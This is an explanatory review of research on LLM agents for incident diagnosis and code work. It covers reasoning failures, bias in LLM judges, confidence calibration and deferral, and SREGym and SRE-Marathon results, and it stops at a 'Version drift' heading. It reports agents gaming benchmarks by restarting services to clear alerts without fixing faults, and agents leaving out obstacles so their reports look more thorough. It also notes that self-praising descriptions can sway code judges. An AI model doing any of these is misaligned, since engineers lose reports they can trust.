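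The study simplifies root cause analysis so that wrong answers reflect poor reasoning rather than trouble with raw data. It gave the models alerts that standard methods had already extracted from the logs, metrics and traces, along with a map of how the system's parts depend on one another. It tested six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, on 152 faults from MicroSS and 148 from the larger Online Boutique. Both applications are made of many small services.

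Riddell and colleagues compared three workflows. In the simplest, the model received everything at once and answered in a single pass. In the second, called ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools. In the third, Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan first and revised it as it worked. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, could not call tools and ran only in the simplest workflow. Each run had to end with three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component and a type of fault.

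Accuracy was low. The best model overall, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in at most 36% of MicroSS runs and 9% of Online Boutique runs, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. The two workflows with tools often did no better than the single pass. Removing the traces usually improved the diagnosis, by up to about 7 points, apparently because the models gave too much weight to calls between services and missed other links, such as which machine a service ran on.

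To find out how the reasoning went wrong, Riddell and colleagues read 170 outputs and sorted the failures into 16 kinds.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Fabricated evidence; events in the wrong order; unsupported causal links; evidence too weak for the claim; anchoring; invalid logic; self-contradiction |
| Specific to diagnosis | Misread metrics; blaming the component that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence about that copy; arbitrary choice of evidence |
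| Procedure | Failure to update a belief; treating an assumed tool result as real; excessive speculation; repetition or stalling; arithmetic errors |

GPT-5 then labelled the failures in 3,073 of the runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of these and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The average run contained about five kinds of failure.

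The risk difference and the relative risk measure how strongly a failure such as anchoring is associated with wrong answers. Suppose 15% of diagnoses with anchoring are correct, compared with 35% of those without it. The risk difference is 15% − 35%, or −20 percentage points. The relative risk is 15%/35%, or 0.43, so a correct answer is 57% less likely when anchoring is present. Both measures are useful because a fall from 2% to 1% halves the chance of a correct answer but affects only one diagnosis in a hundred.

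Four failures stood out: anchoring, stalling, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update a belief. When any of them occurred, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely, whether the answer had to identify the component, the type of fault or both.

These are associations, and a hard incident could easily cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer. Another reason not to read them as causes is that blaming the component that shows the symptom was associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues explain that the models had to give three hypotheses even when they had only one good one, so a run whose first guess was right could still get a failure label for a weak third guess. The results also cover only single faults, and the models were smaller than the best commercial ones, which may anchor less.

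There is little evidence on remedies for anchoring. Riddell and colleagues suggest making the model produce several hypotheses at the start, having it criticize its own reasoning, and checking whether the evidence is sufficient, but they tested none of these. They also suggest sampling several diagnoses and keeping the most common. That could work if separate runs anchor on different things, but if the same prominent alert comes first every time, the runs will produce the same mistake.

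### Bias in models that judge code

Riddell and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to label failures. They chose a judge from outside the six models under test because judges may favour their own output. Software teams also use LLM judges to review diffs and to pick the best of several proposed fixes.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested three judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, from code generation, code repair and unit test generation. They added a one-line note about each answer without changing the code. The notes always favoured the first answer, which was initially the right one. They then swapped the answers so that the notes favoured the wrong one. The table gives the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-4B, on code repair.

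| Note on the first answer | Right answer first | Wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 83.6% | 73.8% |
| Detailed step-by-step reasoning | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| From the judge's own model family | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Preferred by 90% of developers | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 69.2% | 81.3% |

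Even without a note, this judge did better when the right answer came second, so it leaned towards the second answer. Describing the right answer as "refined" raised the judge's accuracy by 10 points, and describing the wrong one that way lowered it by 12. This matters for code review because a pull request normally comes with a description, and an agent that calls its own work refined and correct is supplying this kind of note.

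Qwen3-4B judged an answer less favourably when it was described as extended or as the one most developers preferred, although people who study LLM judges often warn that they prefer long answers. Telling it that an answer came from its own model family made almost no difference. These tests concern descriptions, not real differences in length or authorship, so they don't rule out that a judge favours long code or code in its own style. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work by Moon and colleagues in which redundant code misled judges even though it didn't change the program's behaviour.

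The exact percentages call for some caution because a general-purpose Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44% of inputs, so two rows of the table may cover different pairs. The effect also appeared in a GPT judge, not only in small open models. The GPT judge's accuracy on unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note described the right answer as having rich formatting and entertaining trivia.

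*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) also reports that the order of the answers affects accuracy, with gaps of 8% to 24% for general-purpose models and 10% to 45% for models specially trained as judges. Reward models, which score each answer separately, had no such gap but were weaker judges overall. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) similarly shows ordinary models one solution at a time, which removes order effects and is meant to limit the influence of length.

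A team that needs comparisons can run each pair in both orders, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, and accept a verdict only if the same option wins both times. This stops the order from deciding the winner, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. If Qwen3-4B is right on 74.4% of repair pairs in one order and 79.8% in the other, it can be right in both orders on at most 74.4%. For at least a quarter of the pairs, the team would get no verdict or a wrong one, and would have to run tests or ask a person.

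The team can delete notes about authorship, tone and popularity before the judge sees the code. Comments and length are harder to remove because they are part of the code itself. A program can strip comments, but some comments explain why the code is correct, and a judge without them may make different mistakes.

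## Overconfidence and the calibration of stated certainty

No team can check every output with equal care. Accurate confidence figures would show which outputs need the most attention. The agent in the checkout incident assigned 95% confidence to diagnoses that were right only 60% of the time.

### Measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct:

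P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) explain in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* that the idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

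ECE = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*) |*accₖ* − *confₖ*|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *nₖ* is the number in bin *k*, *accₖ* is the share of those that are correct, and *confₖ* is their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence *pᵢ* and its outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

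Suppose an agent makes 100 root-cause suggestions, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 60 right. All the suggestions fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90|, or 0.30. Each correct suggestion adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each incorrect one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is therefore (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81)/100, or 0.33. Zero is the best possible score on both measures.

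If the agent had stated 60% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its stated confidence would not have helped an engineer with time to check only ten suggestions choose which ten. The agent would have lacked discrimination, the ability to give right answers a higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent with some discrimination might state 90% for half of the 100 suggestions and get 45 of those 50 right, and state 30% for the other half and get 15 right.

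| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50, 30% for 50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The skill score compares the Brier score with that of a baseline that always states the base rate, here 60%. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that only match the baseline and negative for anything worse. According to Spiess and colleagues, Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the journalism site 538 scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches. The AUC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

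### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for each one. A team can average these probabilities over an answer or multiply them together. For an answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 98%, the average is 98% and the product is about 45%. Both figures describe how likely the text is to follow the prompt, and likely code can still be wrong. Spiess and colleagues tested thousands of single-line completions and found that only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. Some companies withhold these probabilities from their customers.

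The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models usually state confidence between 80% and 100%. Its own tests used science questions and models from 2024. When GPT-4o answered expert-level chemistry questions and stated its confidence in the same reply, it got 35% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.49. When it estimated separately how many of ten questions it could answer, the ECE fell to 0.16. On high-school biology, where GPT-4o was right about 95% of the time, the separate estimate was slightly less well calibrated. An estimate for ten questions also doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

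Another method is to run the model several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence. This works with any model, but it takes more compute, and a wrong answer can get high confidence if the model is biased, because all the runs share the bias.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

A team that knows which past answers were right can correct the confidence figures without changing the model. The usual corrections turn a confidence *p* into its log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Temperature scaling divides *z* by a constant *T*. Platt scaling replaces *z* with *az* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. In both cases, the logistic function 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the new value *x* back into a probability. The team picks the constants that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

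With *T* = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%, and 10% becomes 25%. Since 50% stays at 50%, this kind of temperature scaling cannot bring a stated 90% below 50%, even if the model is wrong most of the time. Platt scaling can, because *b* shifts every confidence up or down.

In the example of the 100 suggestions, Platt scaling would lower each stated confidence from 90% to 60%. The ECE would drop from 0.30 to 0, but the AUC would stay at 0.50. The engineer would know how often the suggestions are right on average, but still couldn't tell which ones are more likely to be right.

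Platt scaling with a single pair of constants may also be too crude. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that it is for program repair, where one small edit often decides whether the result is correct, and proposes fitting the scaling locally to more detailed confidence scores.

### Early measurements on code and incidents

Spiess and colleagues compared confidence with correctness in three tasks: writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' own probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, depending on the model, the task and the definition of a correct answer. Rescaling the probabilities generally helped, but asking the models to judge their own code helped only in some settings. On line completion, GPT-3.5's skill score rose from 0 to 0.15 when its prompt included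 similar examples. The models are now old, but later work followed the study in reporting skill scores alongside ECE.

For incidents, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, built a separate confidence estimator that needs only the text of a suggested root cause, so it can work with any model. For each new incident, it retrieves about 15 similar past incidents and their known causes. It then scores the suggestion in two steps:

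1. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether the past incidents contain enough evidence to judge the new one, and answers yes or no after each. The share of yes answers is the first score.
2. GPT-4 compares the suggested cause with the past incidents and rates how plausible it is. The average rating is the second score.

A final calculation converts the two scores into a confidence, using 2,000 incidents whose causes engineers had already established.

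Across five set-ups for generating root causes, the full method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.053 to 0.084, compared with 0.156 to 0.219 without the first step. When the past incidents offered little evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low, and the first score let the estimator adjust for this.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) alone would not show that PACE-LM can sort good suggestions from bad ones. GPT-4 suggested the right cause for 43.4% of incidents in one set-up, so an estimator that always gave 43% confidence would have had an ECE near 0. Better evidence comes from human reviewers, who judged that 86% of the suggestions PACE-LM had rated at 80% or higher in this set-up were clearly or very similar to the true cause. That is about twice the overall rate, but the comparison is loose because GPT-4 made most of the other correctness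 judgements. The method also depends on a large archive of solved incidents, so it will have less relevant evidence when a fault is new.

### Confidence in the security of code

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examined whether models' confidence that their code is secure matches its actual security. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 12,000 programs for 100 short Python tasks that invite security mistakes. After writing each program, the model stated its confidence that the code was secure. A program counted as secure only if it passed its ordinary tests and resisted every attack in the test suite.

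| Model | Secure programs | ECE of stated confidence | At least 80% confident, but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 38.3% |

The last column understates the problem because it is a share of all programs. About 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure. Even if the model had been at least 80% confident in all of them, about 70% of its high-confidence programs would still have been insecure (33.9/(33.9 + 14)), so a gate that accepted programs on that threshold would have let through mostly insecure code.

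Token probabilities did worse still, with an ECE of about 0.80. Agreement among samples seems to have done best, with an ECE near 0, but this result is circular. For each task, Siddiq and colleagues set the confidence in each of 20 programs to the share of the 20 that had passed the security tests, so a team would have to run those tests before it could estimate whether a program would pass them.

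The study's design accounts for some of the overconfidence. The prompt told the model to assume that its code passed the ordinary tests, but a program that failed them still counted as insecure. When Siddiq and colleagues looked only at programs that passed, the ECE fell to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.29 for Qwen. They present this filtering as a remedy, since a team can run its tests before it asks about security, but it rejects 46% to 86% of the programs. The lower figures are still high, and they seem a fairer measure of overconfidence about security itself.

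The models were worse calibrated on 125 tasks from real projects in four programming languages, where each model had to patch a known vulnerability. The ECE was between 0.70 and 0.73. Some patches stopped the project from building and were counted as insecure, but even among those that did build, the ECE was between 0.50 and 0.52. The paper's tables are inconsistent on some of the averages, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The three models were also well behind the best available when the experiments ran in February 2026, and newer models may be better calibrated.

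Siddiq and colleagues then used confidence to choose programs for automatic repair. They corrected the stated figures and sent every program below 50% back to the model that wrote it for up to three attempts. At most 2.4% of these programs became secure. For two of the three models, the process also broke about 69% of the programs that had worked before. Teams can still use low confidence to decide which programs to inspect, even when the model can't fix them.

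### Finding the doubtful lines

A single confidence score for a whole program is of limited use to a reviewer, who wants to know which lines to read closely. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) estimated confidence for every line. They had GPT-4o write solutions to 1,775 programming problems, and it solved 46% of them. For most of the usable failures, stronger models made the smallest repair they could find that passed the tests. The study counted the lines changed by a repair as wrong and the rest as right.

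Gros and Devanbu compared four ways to predict which lines of a generated program were wrong. They took the lowest token probability in each line, asked GPT-4o for its confidence in each line, and generated five more versions of the program to measure how much of each line reappeared. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal representation of a text as input. Their smallest probe used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's representation of GPT-4o's code, so it needed no access to GPT-4o's internals.

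The table gives skill scores for individual lines. The last column covers functions from popular GitHub projects, the most realistic code in the study. The probe used for that column was trained only on the other kinds of problem.

| Method | All problems, unscaled | All problems, Platt scaling | GitHub projects, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Asking GPT-4o | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
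| Five more versions | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Small probe | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Before scaling, every method except the probe did worse than always stating the base rate. After scaling, token probability had a low ECE of 0.01, but its skill score was only 0.03. Scaling had given almost every line nearly the same confidence, much like the agent that always states 60% confidence.

The best method depends on the code. Asking GPT-4o worked well on short exercises but hardly at all on the more realistic GitHub functions. The probe was best overall, but it lost much of its skill on a kind of code it had not been trained on. Comparing several versions worked best on the GitHub functions, perhaps because the models were trained on a great deal of GitHub code and their outputs vary most where they are uncertain about its conventions. This method requires five more generations for every answer,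 though these can run in parallel.

### Why better calibration may not improve the ranking

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether a lower ECE, which many studies count as a success in itself, helps a team decide which answers to accept. They used seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on two classification tasks: telling vulnerable functions from clean ones, and predicting whether a program had a defect and of what type. They computed 13 measures of uncertainty and corrected each with temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a step function that never decreases.

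The ranking was judged by rejecting the least certain answers first and tracking the accuracy of the rest. The area under the resulting curve is high if the wrong answers are rejected early. For one uncertainty measure on the vulnerability task, isotonic regression cut the CodeBERT model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the area stayed at about 0.754. On the defect task, another measure's ECE fell from 72% to 0.1%, but it still ranked answers worse than simpler measures did.

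Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps answers in the same order of confidence. A team that accepts the top 80% of answers will therefore accept the same ones before and after scaling, including the same high-confidence mistakes. The same is true of temperature scaling.

Isotonic regression can make the ranking of answers less useful. It fits a step function, which gives many different scores the same value. If the team's cut-off falls on a step, the team can no longer use the calibrated scores to choose among the answers on that step. Rathnasuriya and Yang call this bucket collapse. They recommend that teams look directly at the answers they would accept and report how many are wrong.

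Their results for temperature scaling are less general. Scaling sometimes increased the ECE, but they had divided the uncertainty score itself by *T*, which differs from the usual method. They also left out code generation, where it is harder to define the confidence of a whole answer.

### Deferral

Deferral means that a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or another tool. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold normally reduces errors among the answers but also reduces coverage.

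The third agent in the first table shows the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. If it answers every case, 40% of its suggestions are wrong. With a threshold of 80%, it answers half the cases and 10% of those answers are wrong. Engineers then have to investigate the other 50 cases, including 15 that the agent had right. This trade-off isn't possible with the agent that always states 60%, because any threshold accepts either all of its suggestions or none.

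A team can set the confidence threshold for acting without a check by comparing the time a check takes with the time a mistake wastes. Suppose that checking a suggestion takes ten minutes and reliably catches a mistake, and that acting on a wrong suggestion wastes an hour. If *p* is the probability that the suggestion is right, acting without a check wastes (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes on average, which is less than ten minutes when *p* is above about 83%. This calculation requires stated confidence to match actual accuracy, not just to rank suggestions correctly. If an agent states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time, its suggestions would clear the threshold, and each unchecked one would waste 24 minutes on average.

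If the costs are unclear, the team can start from the error rate it is willing to accept. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang advise choosing the threshold that gives the highest coverage within that limit on one set of past cases, then testing it unchanged on another set. They also advise counting the most harmful errors separately, which for a vulnerability detector are the dangerous functions it labels as safe. A team faces a similar choice of threshold when it uses a model's risk score to decide which changes need a second reviewer.

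*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposes how to handle deferred cases. If the request is unclear, the system adds detail or generates several candidates and ranks them. If the model lacks knowledge of a library, the system supplies documentation or runs a compiler. If the task is beyond the model, the system splits it into smaller parts. If the result is still doubtful, the system gives no answer. For classification tasks, the paper proposes checking deferred cases with program-analysis tools.

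Most of this framework is still a plan, but the paper has early results for models with 7 billion parameters. At 80% coverage, more than 70% of the accepted answers were correct on a code generation benchmark, and more than 90% were correct on defect prediction. The paper does not give the accuracy at full coverage. In *Beyond Confidence*, similar models got 78% to 80% right on defect prediction when they answered every case. If the two sets of results are comparable, deferring a fifth of the cases roughly halved the error rate.

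The paper also reports results for a version of Platt scaling that gives extra weight to wrong answers when fitting the constants. On the code generation benchmark, this version reduced the ECE of DeepSeek-Coder from 0.223 to 0.072, compared with 0.103 for ordinary Platt scaling. The extra weight makes sense for deferral because a confidence threshold cannot catch wrong answers that have high confidence scores.

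Models can also defer without a threshold by saying they don't know. A benchmark can measure how often a model guesses instead. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 10. It guessed on 20 of the 30 questions it did not answer correctly, or 67%. This guessing rate does not measure calibration, because it would be the same whether the model stated 30% or 95% confidence in its wrong answers.

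Unreported obstacles are a separate problem. If an agent cannot open a log file and leaves this out of its report, its diagnosis looks more thorough than it was. Counting such omissions shows how often reports are incomplete, but it does not measure calibration, because there is no stated probability to compare with the outcome. The diagnosis may also be right despite the omission.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score must be shown in a form the decision-maker can use. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues found that the 153 professional developers they worked with tended to prefer colours to numbers as a sign of how reliable generated code was. Colours are quicker to read, but the display's designer chooses the thresholds. If green covers everything above 80%, a developer whose work requires checking anything below 83%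 cannot tell which green suggestions to check.

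## Brittleness on unfamiliar faults, noise and new versions

A team that calibrates an agent's confidence on past incidents knows how often the agent is right about similar ones. On a different kind of fault, the agent may state the same confidence but be right much less often. Teams often discover this brittleness only when they encounter unfamiliar inputs.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and the inputs it receives in use. An agent's overall success rate depends on the mix of incidents, as in the earlier example of configuration mistakes and hardware faults. If only the mix changes, for example because a team moves to older machines and sees more hardware faults, the team can calculate the new overall rate from the known rates for each kind of incident. It can't do this when a new kind of incident appears, or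 when the agent's success rate on a familiar kind falls because the circumstances around it have changed.

Inputs become unfamiliar in software operations for three main reasons. The fault may be of a kind that was rare or absent in the model's training data. The telemetry may contain noise, meaning irrelevant events mixed with the ones that matter. The software may also have changed since the model's training ended (version drift). These problems need different remedies, since filtering the telemetry won't help a model that lacks the new name of a setting. Outsiders seldom know what text a commercial model was trained on, so researchers have to guess what is familiar to it, usually from the contents of earlier benchmarks.

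### Ninety problems on live systems

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 problems in which an agent has to diagnose and repair a running system. For each problem, the benchmark starts an application on Kubernetes, such as a hotel-booking site or a social network, sends it user traffic and injects a fault. The faults include a wrong network port, buggy code and a disk that returns errors. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and can run commands that change the system. It has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and then attempt a repair. An LLM judge compares the diagnosis with the known cause, and a program checks whether the live system has recovered. A run is a full success only if both the diagnosis and the repair are correct.

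The faults are real defects, unlike many of those in earlier benchmarks. Clark and colleagues report that an agent can "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench by restarting everything in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place.

The tests covered Stratus, a research agent designed for site reliability engineering, with two models, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with one model each. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it. Of the 90 problems, 34 came from older benchmarks, 43 put similar faults into other applications or components, and 13 involved kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked. The table shows full success in the runs without noise.

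| Agent and model | From older benchmarks (34) | Similar faults, new settings (43) | New kinds of failure (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The middle column shows that the fall was not merely due to agents having memorized the older benchmarks, since on the whole they did no worse on the 43 new problems. They had little extra trouble with a known kind of fault in a new application. *Exo* (2026) describes an agent that learned from 21 SREGym incidents and was then tested on 20 unseen ones with the same families of fault in other applications. Its median diagnosis time fell from 81 to 53 seconds and its correctness stayed about the same, so what it had learned carried over between applications, at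 least in speed.

Thirteen problems is a small sample. Stratus's 17.9% is 7 successes in 39 runs, and the three runs on each problem tend to have the same outcome. If they always did, there would be only 13 independent results, and the standard error of Claude Code's 28.2% would be about 12 percentage points. The new failures may also be harder, since several of them have two causes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

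An average success rate can hide this fall, whatever its cause. If 5% of a team's incidents were like the 13 new problems and the rest like the 34 old ones, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would fully succeed on about 61% of them (0.95 × 63.7% + 0.05 × 17.9%). That is about two points below its rate on the old problems alone, a difference few teams would notice. If the share of incidents like the new problems rose to 40%, the success rate would be about 45%.

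Agents also seem to be less familiar with some kinds of task than others. In *DevOps-Gym*, a benchmark of more than 700 tasks from Java and Go projects, agents struggled to resolve reported issues and write tests, and could not handle monitoring or build and configuration work.

### The failing disk and the retry storm

In one of SREGym's new problems, a disk returns occasional errors when programs read files from it, and the databases on that machine crash with an input/output error. Clark and colleagues examined nine runs without noise, three each by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex. No diagnosis scored above 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The diagnoses attributed the problem to a cache dropping its connections, users overloading the cache, or the application handling the error badly. No agent proposed checking the disk, for instance by reading the operating system's log, although this is a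 standard response to such an error.

The agents' choice of commands may partly explain this. Across the benchmark, most of their tool calls were read-only Kubernetes commands, and about 87% of those either showed an object's state or printed an application's logs. These commands provide a lot of information about applications but very little about the underlying hardware.

When one part of an application calls another and gets no reply in time, it usually tries again. To create the retry storm in the hotel-booking application, Clark and colleagues set the time limit to 50 milliseconds and the number of retries to 30, then sent 3,000 requests a second and briefly slowed the processors. Calls timed out, the application repeated them, and the repeats caused more timeouts. In the worst case, 3,000 requests a second could become about 90,000. The retries keep the application overloaded after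 the processors have recovered, which engineers call a metastable failure.

SREGym's metastable problems combine a bad application setting with a tight limit on processor time or memory, which leaves the system too little room to recover. The limit produces no error message, so an agent can find it only by reading the deployment's configuration. The agents reliably found the bad setting but found the limit in only one run. In that run, Codex blamed the limit for the whole failure and dismissed the setting as a side effect, so no agent connected the two causes.

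Clark and colleagues write that a repair should remove the limit and restart the application, but some runs got the service working by correcting the setting and restarting. The tight limit was presumably still there afterwards, so another bad setting could break the service again.

An unfamiliar fault can also lead an agent to hallucinate a cause. In another of these problems, a bad setting made every service spend too much time clearing out unused memory. One agent noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services' records of the same request. It never checked the memory setting. Instead, it concluded that a nonexistent network rule was delaying traffic by about 150 milliseconds in each direction, and proposed repairs to that rule.

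### Noise

For the noisy runs, Clark and colleagues injected two random disturbances every five minutes, such as a brief network delay or the restart of an unrelated component. Each lasted two minutes and cleared on its own. Across all 90 problems, full success fell from 54.8% to 39.6% for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 60.7% to 53.7% for Claude Code, and from 53.3% to 45.9% for Codex. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 started much lower and fell only slightly, from 27.4% to 26.7%.

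Noise mainly made diagnoses less accurate. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell by 10 points, but its repair rate barely changed. The exception was Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time and whose repair rate fell by 17 points.

The agents tended to stop at the first plausible anomaly (anchoring), and noise creates more anomalies for them to stop at. Ordinary quirks of the system can mislead them in the same way. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a required setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus focused on a different component that had a low memory limit, and Claude Code focused on the tracing system. In another problem, the fault was an invalid database password. One agent suggested the password command several times as a possible cause but settled on a lack of memory. Palcuie (2026), in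 *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, similarly reports that in incident response at Anthropic, models are excellent at reading logs and traces but struggle to tell causes from correlations.

On the 13 new kinds of failure, three of the four combinations did better with noise. Two gained only one successful run out of 39, but Claude Code went from 11 to 19. There is no obvious reason irrelevant disturbances would help, so chance seems the likelier explanation. If so, Claude Code's 28.2% without noise was probably unusually low. Averaged over both conditions, it fully succeeded on about 56% of the old problems and 38% of the new failures, a much smaller fall than the table suggests. For Codex and for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the averages still fall by about 40 percentage points.

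### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

An agent can repair a system after misdiagnosing it. The table uses the runs without noise, and its last column is calculated from the rates of repair and full success.

| Agent and model | Repaired after a right diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share of repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% | 30% |
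| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% | 16% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% | 32% |

Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. In some runs the agent recognized a symptom and applied a remedy that often works for it, without understanding the cause. In others it tried a repair, saw that the failure persisted, and formed a new hypothesis. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Some of these agents may therefore have understood the fault by the end, even though they had submitted a wrong diagnosis.

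A recovered service is thus weak evidence that the accompanying diagnosis was correct. After the incident, engineers use that diagnosis to decide what to change so that the failure does not return. In SREGym, a program confirmed that the fault was gone, but a production team usually sees only that the alert has stopped, and a restart can stop it temporarily. Between 11% and 32% of correct diagnoses also did not lead to a repair.

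### Faults that overlap and software that keeps changing

In SREGym, the agent knows that something is wrong and has one problem to solve. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes both advantages. In its main test, about 60 faults arrive over an hour, and around six are active at a time on average. Every two minutes the agent receives the list of alerts and has 110 seconds to act. It can keep notes between turns. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes whether or not anyone has repaired it.

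Many of the faults come from changes to the code or configuration, and the code changes pass the service's unit tests. One code change adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects everything that costs less than a dollar. After such changes, what an agent learned about the system ten minutes earlier may no longer be true, although the agent can read the current code.

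Tian and colleagues compared ten methods of handling software faults, running the nine that use a language model with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. For each fault, a method earns a third of the credit for grouping the alerts into an incident, a third for naming the responsible service and the faulty code, setting or other artefact, and a third for repairing the fault in time. A later step counts only if the earlier ones succeeded. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, using fixed rules to group the alerts and a model that makes a single plan each turn. The second-best scored 33.5 without a language model, using only a table that assigns an action, such as a rollback, to each type of alert. Claude Code scored about 14 with either model, while Codex scored 8 with Kimi K2.5 and 20 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

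No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Agents that acted usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. In one case, Claude Code identified a service that needed a rollback but first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It rolled back two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late to count. Four of the methods left users with 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than with no intervention when they used Kimi K2.5, but fewer when they used GPT-5.6 Luna.

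The repair rate partly measures speed. The methods that grouped alerts well with Kimi K2.5 typically took two and a half to three minutes to detect a fault, which is most of the time the shortest faults lasted. When Tian and colleagues injected only five faults and left them in place, an agent using the ReAct workflow repaired half of them, compared with 18% of ten faults and 0.6% in the full test. These runs also differed in other ways, such as how often the agent could act, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to the number of faults. Small gaps between methods mean little, because the same agent scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three schedules for one application. Tian and colleagues also chose two cheap models, neither of which was the most capable available.

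### Version drift

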